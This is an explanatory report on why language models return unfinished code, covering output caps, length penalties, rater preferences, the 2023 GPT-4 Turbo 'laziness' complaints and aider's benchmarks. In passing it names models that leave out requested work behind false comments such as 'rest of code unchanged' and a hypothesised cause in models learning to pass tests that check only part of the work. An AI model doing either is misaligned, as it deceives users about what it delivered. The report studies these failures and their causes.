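# Length penalties, output limits and unfinished work by language models

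## What truncated work is, and which training choices could cause it

Large language models sometimes return less than the user asked for, such as a program with gaps in it or only the opening part of a long job. Users often call this laziness, as many did with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in 2023 and 2024. The word implies that the model wants to save effort, but the behaviour can have other explanations. Developers limit how long an answer may be, and they adjust training so that answers are not rewarded just for being long. They also pay for the computing behind every word, and the people who rate answers for them may prefer short ones. Length pressure is any training choice, setting or instruction that favours shorter output.

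Suppose a programmer pastes in a file of five functions and asks for the complete file back with error logging added to each function. One answer stops mid-line in the fourth function. Another contains two rewritten functions followed by the comment "rest of code unchanged". A third ends properly but contains only three functions.

The file that breaks off mid-line is a case of hard truncation, in which generation stops at a length limit before the model ends its turn. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's document on how its models should behave, explains that the application sets the maximum length, while the model generates the signal that ends its turn. Most APIs (the interfaces through which other software calls a model) report whether the limit or the model's signal ended a response, so hard truncation is the easiest of these failures to diagnose. A wordy answer can cause it as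 easily as a large task. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) gives the example of a request to summarise a codebase that produces a long, redundant explanation, which is cut off at the API's limit.

"Rest of code unchanged" is an elision, which leaves out part of the requested output and marks the gap with a comment, a summary or an ellipsis. Here the comment is also false, since the programmer wanted changes in all five functions. A placeholder is text such as "add logic here" in place of working code the user requested. The user can often fill an elision by pasting the original back in, but a placeholder may have no original.

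A tidy file that lacks two functions is a partial completion, and nothing in the file shows that they are missing. *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and Codestral 25.01 left out whole functions when researchers asked them to write comments for existing code.

Users sometimes need a model to leave text out. *AiXapply* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming assistant in which a large model writes only the changed part of a file and uses the comment "... existing code ..." to mark where the original text belongs. A smaller model then copies that text in. The comment is a fault only if it remains in the finished file. The paper's list of errors groups leftover comments with truncation as invalid output, and lists missing lines or blocks separately.

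Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) classify unfinished code differently in *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*. They put code that stops early and code with whole blocks missing into one category, as faults that prevent a program from compiling, and list empty function bodies separately, under poor code quality. The first category is awkward for a study of causes because an output limit readily explains a file that breaks off, but not a tidy file with only three of its five intended functions, which may compile.

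Newer models still give incomplete answers. In *Should I Give Up Now?*, Tie, Yao and colleagues (2026) observed people building a web page with ChatGPT. They found incomplete answers in 40% of cases with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and in 25% with the newer GPT-5.1, which only six developers used. Some requests contributed to the problem because they were vague or asked for too much at once. Answer length did not differ significantly between helpful and unhelpful cases (p = 0.817), so a short answer is not a reliable sign of an incomplete one.

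### Tokens, time and money

Models read and write in tokens, units that are typically a word or a piece of a word. An output cap is the maximum number of tokens a model may generate in one response. A model generates tokens in sequence, each depending on those before it, so a longer answer takes more time on expensive hardware.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded Code Editing*, measured the time and cost of longer output on 225 programming problems. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 both wrote about 26 tokens a second, so the time each took was roughly proportional to the length of its output. DeepSeek-V3 produced 357,100 tokens in 3.76 hours, at a cost of $0.73. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, produced 2.6 million tokens in 27.31 hours, at a cost of $6.54. DeepSeek-R1 also solved 67.6% of the problems within two attempts, compared with 56.0% for DeepSeek-V3,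 so a developer who cuts output to save money may lose quality.

Asking a model for a whole edited file is especially wasteful, because most of the output is copied from the original. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical software update changes 15% of the code. In the training data they built, the edited files average 3,366.9 tokens, while the sketches of the edits average 293.5. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 14 seconds to write a diff, which lists only the changed lines and their surroundings, and 109 seconds to write the full file. But the diff led to a correct file in 56.0% of cases, compared with 91.6% for the full rewrite.

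A company that serves a model to many users therefore has a commercial reason to prefer abbreviated code. Any claim that it acted on that reason when training a particular chat model needs separate evidence.

### Where length enters training

Developers build a chat model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. That text includes tutorials and forum posts that show only the interesting lines of a program, so a model could learn to leave out the rest before anyone trains it to answer questions.

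*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, as training on pairs of prompts and responses, again by next-token prediction, which teaches the model to follow instructions and format its answers. If the examples contain only short answers, the model gets no practice at writing long ones. Long examples can also be cut short. Wang and colleagues put the usual limit for a training example at around 8,192 tokens, which developers choose to save memory, and a longer file loses its end.

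In the next stage, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model on many such choices so that it can score answers nobody has rated. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this score at best a proxy for the real objective and lists length bias among the method's known problems. Length bias is the tendency of raters or reward models to score longer answers higher regardless of their content. A developer may counter it with a length penalty, a term that lowers the reward as the response grows. If the penalty is too strong, answers that are too short receive higher rewards than better, longer ones.

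Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Any preference about length then comes from which pairs they select. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, reports that the developers promoted concise responses in the preference tuning of the Instruct version, which they designed for quick everyday replies. This does not establish that the model omits requested work, since a concise answer can still be complete.

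In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each task, called rollouts, and training raises the probability of the outputs that score well. The score may come from the reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training may also include a length penalty or a cap on rollout length. If a rollout hits the cap before it reaches its answer, an automatic check gives it no reward, so training favors attempts that finish in time.

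*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, trained Olmo 3 models with maximum lengths of 32,000 tokens in supervised fine-tuning, 16,000 in DPO, and 8,192 for responses in reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers allowed the Think version, which reasons at length, responses of up to 32,000 tokens. A file of five ordinary functions fits comfortably within all of these limits, so the limits alone are a weak explanation for functions missing from a short file.

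The company that runs a product can also shorten a model's output after training by lowering the output cap, adding a hidden instruction to be brief, or reducing the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks and writes before it finishes. These changes don't alter the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Few developers of commercial models publish their training settings, so outsiders have to test each possible cause described here by studying how the models behave.

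### What "non-motivational" means

A non-motivational cause of unfinished work does not require the model to have a goal of saving effort. Training can create such causes because it selects among outputs. Lambert contrasts supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model token by token towards a given text, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on whole responses and shows the model which kinds are better and which to avoid.

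Suppose, with invented numbers, that early in reinforcement learning the model returns the full five-function file in seven attempts out of ten and an elided version in the other three. The reward model scores the elided version slightly higher, perhaps because the raters whose judgments trained it liked short answers and did not check every function. Each round of training then makes elision a little more likely, until it becomes the usual answer. This can happen without the model disliking work or representing effort at all, and the computing saved by a short answer benefits the company that runs the model.

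The term describes the cause and leaves open what that cause may have produced inside the model. Training that selects for short output could in principle give the model something that functions like a goal of being brief, and proving that a length penalty was used would not rule this out. But an omission that such selection can explain is not by itself evidence of that goal.

### The signs each cause should leave

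Length pressure is one explanation for truncated work that doesn't involve the model's motivation. There are three other main ones: the model may be unable to do the whole job, it may imitate human text that has the same gaps, or it may have learned to pass tests that check only part of the work. Each cause should leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | Sign to expect | Evidence against it |
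|---|---|---|
| Output cap | Omissions occur near the limit and vanish when the developer raises it | Gaps in answers that end far below the limit |
| Length penalty | Omissions grow with the length of the task and shrink when the user demands completeness | The same rate of omission in short and long tasks |
| Rater preference | Gaps appear where raters do not look, such as deep inside a long file | Gaps just as common in conspicuous places |
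| Product setting | Behaviour changes when the setting changes, with the weights fixed | The same behaviour with the setting removed |
| Lack of ability | Demanding completeness does not help | Complete work as soon as the user insists |
| Imitation of human text | The same habit appears before preference training | A habit that begins only with preference training |
| Reward for passing tests | Gaps appear in code that the tests do not run | Gaps just as common in code that the tests do run |

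These are predictions from how each mechanism works, not findings about any model. Several causes can act together. A developer might raise the output cap, which fixes every file that broke off mid-line, and still see "rest of code unchanged" because of a length penalty. Different causes can also produce similar symptoms. A cap on rollouts during training could teach a model to finish early, and it would then omit work even when its output is far shorter than the cap that applies in use.

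Asking a model for a complete answer may not show whether its short answers come from length pressure or lack of ability. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word essay and got 326 words. When they added an instruction to be as exhaustive as possible, they got 988, so the model could write at that length. A DeepSeek model went from 130 words to 712, still well short of the request. But when the task was to list and explain at least eight problems, GPT-4o's answer was slightly shorter with the exhaustive instruction, at 269 words against 299. Ma and Liu also raised the randomness of the output when they added the instruction, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference. They suggest both excessive training for conciseness and a limited capacity to handle several demands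 at once as explanations, but their experiment cannot separate the two.

Lack of ability can produce the kind of file that users call lazy. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, a correct sketch of an edit and asked it to merge the sketch into the original code. The model changed the functions it was supposed to, but dropped or wrongly edited two others, `tree_andmap` and `tree_ormap`, that should have stayed the same. The researchers attributed such errors to small models' weak handling of long inputs. Extra training on the merging task improved the results for every size of Qwen2.5-Coder they tried.

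## GPT-4 Turbo and the placeholder complaints of 2023 and 2024

The best-known complaints about lazy language models concern GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released to developers as a preview in November 2023. The preview, gpt-4-1106-preview, had a context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of 128,000 tokens, enough for more than 300 pages. OpenAI said it had optimized the model's performance and could therefore halve the price of output, from $0.06 to $0.03 per thousand tokens.

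The model's output limit was far smaller than its input limit. One developer requested up to 6,000 tokens of output and got an error message giving the maximum as 4,096. The developer then found the same limit in OpenAI's documentation and quoted it in a forum thread, *Gpt-4-1106-preview Context Length?* A user could therefore paste in a file that was too long for the model to return in full in one response.

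By late November, users were complaining about much smaller jobs. *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) describes a request by Matthew Wensing, a startup founder, for roughly 50 lines of code. ChatGPT gave him a few examples and suggested he use them as a template for the rest. Nick Dobos, an app developer, asked for the game Pong and got code containing placeholders and to-do notes, which kept appearing after he told the model not to write them. Digital Trends reported Dobos's case and that of Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who compared new sessions with ones he had run in July. He wanted GPT-4 to fix his code, but it now explained how to fix it instead.

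These are anecdotes, and nobody knew how common the problem was. Matsakis noted that two OpenAI employees had publicly attributed at least some cases to a known software bug. She added that users could sometimes get the full work by asking differently, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for those cases.

### The users' theories

Many users suspected that OpenAI was shortening ChatGPT's answers to save money. Matsakis cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, made before GPT-4 came out, that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run. In mid-November OpenAI had also temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded its capacity. Shorter answers would have reduced both the cost and the load, but Matsakis found no evidence that OpenAI was shortening them deliberately.

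OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-4 Turbo* says the model was designed to be "a cheaper, better version of GPT-4". But a developer can make each token cheaper without shortening answers. The incentive to shorten answers also differed between products. ChatGPT subscribers paid a flat monthly fee, so every extra token cost OpenAI money, while API customers paid for each token they received. OpenAI may still have trained one model for both groups.

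A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why I Think GPT Is Now Lazy*, offered a more specific theory. It put the longest answers at about 850 tokens and suggested that OpenAI ran the model in fixed cycles of 850 to 1,024 tokens to process many users' requests together. Under this theory, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach the model to finish within one cycle, and the model learned to use placeholders to fit. The post called this "entirely speculation" and included no measurements of answer length.

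This theory depends on the training step, because a cap alone would cut answers off at the limit. It also predicts complete answers to small requests. Wensing's 50 lines of code would normally fit within 850 tokens, so his case is evidence against the theory, though it is only one case. Other users guessed that the model had learned from human writing to slow down in December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* described this idea as unproven.

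### OpenAI's statements and the January model

On December 8, 2023, OpenAI replied through the official ChatGPT account on X that it had not updated the model since November 11, that the change "certainly isn't intentional", and that it was looking into a fix (OpenAI, 2023). Some users asked how a model could get worse if nobody had changed it. In a follow-up quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI explained that it did not mean the model had changed itself. It said differences in behaviour could be subtle and affect only some prompts, so customers and employees might take a long time to notice them. On this account, the problem could have arrived with the November 11 version and gone unnoticed for weeks.

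According to CIO Dive, OpenAI also said that separate training runs on the same data could produce models with noticeably different writing styles, refusal behaviour and test results. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reports that OpenAI tested new models before release with offline evaluations and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. OpenAI did not say whether any of these tests counted placeholders.

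The statement about intent amounts to a denial that OpenAI made the model omit work on purpose. It does not mention cost, a hidden cap or a length penalty, or rule out a side effect. A company could penalise long answers to make a chatbot less wordy and get placeholders that nobody wanted. Such a side effect is also compatible with variation between training runs, since two runs with the same penalty could produce different habits.

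On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released a new preview, gpt-4-0125-preview. The announcement, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), described it as more thorough at tasks such as code generation and "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". OpenAI published no test results for this claim. The fix applied only to the GPT-4 Turbo preview, as Nield, in *Has ChatGPT been getting a little lazy for you?*, pointed out, so people using other models could not expect a change. On February 4, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy", a remark reported by Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*

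OpenAI never published the cause of the problem or what it changed to fix it. It later wrote a rule on long answers into its *Model Spec*, but the rule does not explain what happened in 2023. The best evidence about the cause comes from an outside programmer who could access the models only through the API.

### How aider measured elision

Aider is a terminal tool for editing code with a language model. In December 2023 its developer, Paul Gauthier, published a benchmark designed to provoke and measure the omission of code, and described it in *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*. His existing benchmark had 133 Python exercises, most of which needed only a few dozen lines of code. GPT-4 Turbo typically left out code in only two or three of them, which were among the longest and involved refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

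For the new benchmark, Gauthier searched nine popular open-source Python projects for large classes, which group related functions called methods. He chose methods that a programmer could move out of their class without rewriting them, and he required the whole class to contain at least twice as much code as the method. In each of the resulting 89 tasks, the model had to turn one method into a standalone function with the same name and update any code that called it. The task is close to cutting and pasting, so it needs little problem-solving, but the model must reproduce a long passage exactly.

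To detect omitted code, Gauthier used Python's syntax tree, the structure into which Python converts a program before running it. Each statement, name and operation is a node in the tree, but comments are not, so a model that replaces twenty lines with the comment "include original method body" loses all the nodes those lines contained. The benchmark checks that the edited file is valid Python, that the new function has about as many nodes as the original method, and that the original class is still there and has shrunk by about that many nodes. For example, if a method had 180 nodes and the new function had 30, the model would fail the task even if it left no comment to mark the gap.

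Gauthier called this a basic sanity check, not a rigorous test, because it does not show that the program still works. He also counted new comments containing an ellipsis and found that the two measures closely agreed.

He ran the tasks with two edit formats, the layouts a tool tells a model to use for its changes. In the search/replace format, the model quotes the existing lines and then writes their replacements. In a unified diff, the format the version-control program Git uses to display changes, the model writes both in one passage, with a minus sign before each line to remove and a plus sign before each line to add.

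GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks with search/replace blocks and 61% with unified diffs, and the number of tasks in which it wrote lazy comments fell from 12 to 4. The older June 2023 version of GPT-4 improved from 26% to 59% with the same change. Its 8,000-token context window was too small for 28% of the files, so it could score at most 72%. With unified diffs, it therefore passed about 82% of the tasks it could attempt, although those tasks involved smaller files and may have been easier.

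GPT-4 Turbo's score of 20% means that it failed about 71 tasks, but only 12 tasks had lazy comments. Switching to unified diffs produced about 36 more passes and only eight fewer tasks with lazy comments. Some of the failures without lazy comments may still have been omissions, and others were probably edits that aider could not apply or that left the file broken. The score by itself is therefore a poor measure of elision. The count of lazy comments is better evidence, though it is based on small numbers.

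Besides changing the layout, Gauthier told the model to rewrite whole blocks of code instead of scattered lines, and editing errors rose by 30% to 50% when he removed that instruction. He also wrote software that could apply imperfect diffs, and without it errors on the older benchmark increased ninefold. Better handling of faulty edits could account for much of the rise in the score, although it could not remove a lazy comment that the model had already written.

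Gauthier also tried the emotional appeals that users were recommending. He told the model that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatised by truncated code. Scores fell with both edit formats. Prompts that described the model as tireless and diligent also did much worse than unified diffs. The failure of the promised tip is only weak evidence against the idea that the model would put in more effort for a reward, because the tip was fictional.

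### The later models on the same tasks

Gauthier tested the January 2024 model soon after OpenAI released it. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reported that it did worse than the November model with unified diffs but better with search/replace blocks. Because both models did best with unified diffs, Gauthier concluded that the new one seemed lazier overall. A model with vision followed in April. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) reported that it scored 34%, which made it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo model "by a significant margin".

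Aider's *Refactoring leaderboard*, last updated in April 2025, lists models' scores on the same 89 tasks and the share of tasks in which each model followed the edit format correctly.

| Model | Edit format | Tasks passed | Format followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Unified diff | 50.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | Unified diff | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Unified diff | 34.1% | 30.7% |
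| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Search/replace | 21.4% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | Search/replace | 62.9% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Search/replace | 64.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Search/replace | 92.1% | 91.0% |

The November model scored 50.6% on the leaderboard and 61% in the original article, and the leaderboard does not explain the difference. A ten-point gap between results for the same model is a reason for caution about small differences between models. The January and April models are less than half a point apart, so the leaderboard does not support the claim that the April model was the laziest by a significant margin.

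The January model scored 17 points lower than the November model. Malformed edits do not readily explain the drop, since the January model followed the format more often. It may have omitted more code or made other mistakes in well-formed edits. Gauthier did not publish counts of lazy comments for either later model, so his benchmark does not show which.

These results partly conflict with OpenAI's claim of a fix, but they do not refute it. The improvement with search/replace blocks is consistent with the claim. OpenAI was also describing code generation in general, and most ChatGPT users do not ask for diffs. A change that reduced placeholders in ordinary chat could have left performance on aider's long refactoring tasks unchanged or made it worse. The results show that any improvement did not extend to every kind of coding task.

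The April model did almost as well as its predecessors on short problems. It solved 62% of the 133 older exercises, where earlier GPT-4 models had solved 63% to 66%, and Gauthier thought the difference was probably not statistically significant. It was weaker at editing long files, which is consistent with either length pressure or a limited ability to copy long passages accurately.

### What the benchmark rules out

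In his December comparison, Gauthier kept the same model and output cap and changed only aider's instructions and its handling of the edits. Lazy comments fell from 12 tasks to 4, so neither the model's weights nor the cap alone can determine how often it leaves out code. The cap also stayed at 4,096 tokens across models with different scores. Microsoft, which sold access to the same models, listed that figure for the November and April versions, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo Preview* documentation lists it for the preview line that included the January version.

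Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, also had an output limit of about 4,000 tokens. According to Aider's *Sonnet is the opposite of lazy* (2024), it often wrote so much code that it hit the limit and broke off in the middle. Gauthier changed aider to ask for a continuation each time and join the pieces, which raised the model's score from 55.1% to 64.0%. The limit therefore kept Sonnet from completing some tasks by cutting off its code, but it did not make the model write placeholders.

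Sonnet's long answers were partly waste. It often quoted nearly a whole file and wrote it out again to make a few small changes, so Gauthier added an instruction to keep edits concise. Tool developers also apply length pressure, for reasons unrelated to the model's developer.

The benchmark also makes it unlikely that ChatGPT's hidden instructions were the only cause, because aider used GPT-4 Turbo through the API, with its own instructions, and still got placeholder comments. Hidden instructions could still explain some complaints. Mollick had noticed that the mobile version of ChatGPT used a different prompt, which led to shorter answers.

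A simple learned limit on length does not fit well either. In both aider's version of unified diffs and its search/replace blocks, the model writes the old block of code and then the new one, so the two formats need about the same amount of text. If GPT-4 Turbo had learned only to stop writing after a certain number of tokens, changing the format should have made little difference.

The model's habit of leaving out code may still depend on the kind of text it is writing. Gauthier suggested that a unified diff makes the model write as though a program will read the result. Programs that apply diffs are strict, while a person reading a chat reply can understand "add logic here". Pretraining could create this habit, because tutorials and forum answers often skip parts of a program, while Git generates diffs automatically and includes every changed line. Preference training could also create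 it if a length penalty or raters' taste for short answers affected chat replies more than other output. Both explanations predict fewer lazy comments in diffs.

Testing a version of GPT-4 Turbo from before preference training could separate the two, but OpenAI has not released those weights. The Decoder mentioned another theory, that OpenAI had cut costs through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Distillation might explain weaker results on coding problems, but it would not by itself explain why the same model left fewer gaps in one format than in another.

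### Abbreviated edits as a design choice

Some coding tools depend on the model omitting unchanged code. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* explains that a tool that edits files must identify which file the model is changing and how, so its instructions specify an edit format. The model then writes only the part that changes, and a program merges it into the file.

A small omission can make an edit fail if the merging program requires an exact match. In one of aider's examples, the model is changing a greeting but leaves out a comment when it quotes the original lines, so the program cannot find the quoted passage. Aider then tries progressively looser methods, such as ignoring differences in indentation or splitting the edit into smaller pieces. The same omission can therefore cause a failed edit in one tool but not in another.

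Other tools, such as the one Jiang and colleagues built, leave the merging to a second language model. If the first model writes "... existing code ..." in a chat window, the user has to do the merging because there is no second model. A model trained to abbreviate edits for such tools could do the same in chat. OpenAI has not said whether it trained GPT-4 Turbo on abbreviated edits, so this is only a possible cause of the 2023 complaints.

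Better evidence of such a carry-over comes from a later OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had trained to write edits in its own format, V4A. Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025), in *Diff-XYZ*, tested models on 1,000 real code changes in five programming languages. When the researchers asked for a unified diff without describing the format, GPT-4.1 often produced V4A anyway, and only 34% of its diffs led to exactly the right file. With a description, 76% did.

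In another test, the researchers gave the models an old file and a diff and asked for the complete new file. GPT-4.1 got the file exactly right in 92% of cases under a general instruction to be a helpful assistant, but in only 81% when that instruction also described the diff format. The researchers suggest that the description sometimes led the model to return a diff instead of the file. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, dropped from 70% to 5%. Claude 4 Sonnet was unaffected, scoring 95% without the description and 96% with it. Describing an abbreviated format may therefore cause some models to abbreviate their output even when the user has asked for the whole file.

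In the study, larger models did better with search/replace than with unified diffs, the format aider had found to work best. GPT-4o's edits produced exactly the right file 73% of the time with search/replace, compared with 41% with unified diffs. The advantage Gauthier measured for unified diffs in 2023 may have been specific to that year's GPT-4 models or to his way of applying diffs.

GPT-4o also wrote nearly the same new code in both formats. Glukhov and colleagues scored how closely the added lines matched the correct ones, from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o got 0.90 with unified diffs and 0.91 with search/replace. Its unified diffs therefore failed mainly because of errors elsewhere in the edit, not because it left out new code. However, the test gave the model the finished code to copy from, which makes omission less likely than in ordinary programming, and the researchers did not count placeholders.

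## Rater preferences and length penalties in reward models

Preference training usually makes a model's answers longer unless the developer corrects for length. This is evidence against preference training as a cause of unfinished work, because rewarding long answers should make comments such as "rest of code unchanged" rarer. If preference training does teach models to leave work out, the more likely causes are raters who favour short answers in some situations and the length corrections developers add when answers become too wordy.

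In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. On WebGPT, where people had compared answers to general questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, where users' votes replaced ratings, it grew from 203 to 257. On RLCD, a set of conversations in which a language model wrote the preferred and rejected answers under different instructions, it grew from 59 to 94.

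To see how much of the improvement came from length alone, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into length bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, perhaps because the Stack Exchange answers were already close to the length limit.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. OpenAI models acting as judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The researchers acknowledged that the judges may favour long answers. But the judges did not choose on length alone. When another method picked the longest of eight samples, they preferred its answers only 48% of the time, even though its answers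 were longer.

The effect varies between models. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) ran PPO on conversations that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Answers became 34% longer for their Alpaca model, 7% longer for LLaMA and 2% longer for BLOOMZ.

Later work finds much the same. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) saw answers grow from 198 to 261 tokens on WebGPT with a newer model, Vicuna-7B, though the problem did not appear with every model and dataset they tried. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, AAAI 2026) still describes length bias as common in reward models and proposes training on pairs of answers constructed to separate content quality from wordiness.

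### What raters reward

Raters' own preference for length is weaker than these results suggest. Singhal and colleagues found that people preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs and 59.6% of Stack Exchange pairs.

The reward model amplified this small tilt toward longer answers. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length, where 1 would mean that the scores rose exactly in line with length. Its predictions for most of the training pairs had low confidence. Its high-confidence predictions mostly followed length, including many that were wrong.

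In the 2024 interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman, who then led OpenAI's post-training team, told Dwarkesh Patel that some of language models' wordiness might come from how developers collect ratings. Raters tend to judge one message at a time, so a clarifying question, or a short reply that invites a follow-up, looks less complete than an answer that covers every possibility. He added that people often like the "big info dumps" they get from models.

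This kind of rating should discourage a model from writing three functions and offering to write the other two later. It is less likely to discourage a gap in the middle of a long file, because a rater who skims the file can miss it. The point about hidden gaps is an inference from Schulman's account, since he did not discuss them.

Schulman also raised the open question of whether people prefer shorter answers when they have to wait for the text to appear on screen. They may not mind skipping some text if the whole answer appears at once. He gave no measurements. If he is right, users of a slow chat product could favour shorter answers in their ratings than paid raters who see the finished text. Either group might still be glad to wait for a complete file they had asked for.

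There is less evidence about code. The Stack Exchange votes are the most relevant data, but voters judge explanation and code together, and neither Singhal and colleagues nor Bu and colleagues, who also tested on this data, separated the two. An excellent Stack Exchange answer may also show only the lines that matter, and a vote for it does not mean that the voter would accept the same fragment after asking for a whole file.

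Some developers have avoided asking general raters about code. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public set of ratings that NVIDIA collected from about 1,000 people in the United States. The raters lacked programming expertise, so the researchers removed prompts containing snippets of popular programming languages.

A reward model trained on ratings of other text can affect the code a language model writes. Schulman told Patel that a preference model trained for helpfulness generalises to some extent to technical subjects, and that it may not need any programming examples to produce reasonable behaviour there. A preference about length might transfer in the same way. If raters reward concise answers to everyday questions, the reward model could score concise code higher, even if no rater ever compared a stub with a working file.

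### How developers correct for length

The simplest correction is a linear penalty. If *r* is the reward model's score and *L* is the number of tokens in the answer, training uses *r* − λ*L*, where λ (lambda) is the penalty per token. At a λ of 0.0001, an extra thousand tokens lowers the score by 0.1, whether they contain repetition or three functions the user asked for. Some developers also penalise the length of a model's reasoning, which raises different questions because the user did not request the reasoning.

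Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty that adds (1 − *L*/*N*)σ to the reward, where *L* is the answer's length, *N* is a length they did not want answers to exceed, and σ measures how widely rewards vary within a batch. Each extra token lowers the reward by σ/*N*. On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, training with this penalty failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, the average answer was 72 tokens long, compared with 94 under ordinary PPO and 59 before PPO, and the judges preferred the new answers to those of ordinary PPO only 44% of the time. In none of these experiments did the penalty produce a model that wrote less than the one they had started with.

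Another approach is to balance the training data by length. Singhal and colleagues removed training pairs until the preferred answer was longer than the rejected one as often as it was shorter, by similar margins. The correlation between length and reward fell close to zero on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. Reward models can therefore learn to favour length from data in which longer answers have no overall advantage.

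Other methods score length separately. ODIN, a method that Bu and colleagues tested, gives one reward model two outputs. Training pushes the first output to track the answer's length. It pushes the second, which is meant to capture quality, to be uncorrelated with length. The developer then discards the length score and trains the chat model on the quality score.

Shen and colleagues trained two models together to reduce length bias in the reward model. The large one learned from the full text. The much smaller one read text blurred by random noise, so it could learn little more than simple patterns such as length. It was meant to absorb the length bias, and the researchers kept only the large model after training. Alpaca's answers became 15% shorter than under ordinary PPO, and human judges preferred them, with a score of 57% when a tie counts as half a win. Shen and colleagues said their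 method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

Requiring a quality score to be uncorrelated with length can remove real differences in quality. Suppose a batch of training examples contained only complete files of one length and stubs of another. The score would be uncorrelated with length only if the files and the stubs received the same average score, so the correction would erase the difference between finished and unfinished work. Real batches are more varied, and raters' preferences work against this effect. But when complete answers tend to be longer, part of the relationship between length and reward is legitimate.

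Linear corrections also assume that every token adds the same amount of bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption and corrects scores after the reward model is trained. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes that method as fitting a straight line to answers of similar length, so the slope can differ between short and long answers.

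Zhao and colleagues go further and fit a curve relating reward to length. They first train an ordinary reward model with its length bias intact. They then train a small second model to predict the reward from the length of each answer alone. Finally, the reward model continues to learn which answers people prefer, while a second objective discourages scores that the small model can predict. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps so that the curve is updated as the bias changes.

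Reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly for longer answers. A developer who measures the bias on short answers and applies the same per-token penalty to a long file would therefore overcorrect.

Bu and colleagues let the length correction depend on the request. Their reward model produces separate scores for quality and length, and a third component uses the prompt to set how much length counts. In principle, it could learn to allow long answers to prompts such as "explain this in detail" or "return the whole file". They tested it mainly on general questions and did not report how it handles requests for complete code.

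### NVIDIA's rated verbosity

Anthropic has said that it trains its models to be less verbose, but few companies publish the formula they use. NVIDIA is an exception. Its raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) explains that the reward model predicts all five scores and that a weighted sum can combine them into one reward. NVIDIA found that this method separated real helpfulness from length better than simple comparisons between answers.

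A developer could give verbosity a negative weight, which would create a length penalty based on human judgment instead of a token count. If raters judged verbosity relative to the request, a complete 3,000-token file would not count as verbose, and the penalty would fall mainly on padding. If they gave long answers high verbosity scores regardless of the request, the penalty would fall on the file too.

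In the training runs that Wang and colleagues describe for HelpSteer2, verbosity had no weight at all. They computed the score as follows:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The researchers chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on a benchmark for reward models. Rating verbosity was still useful because it gave the reward model a separate score for wordiness, which the researchers argue kept length out of the other scores.

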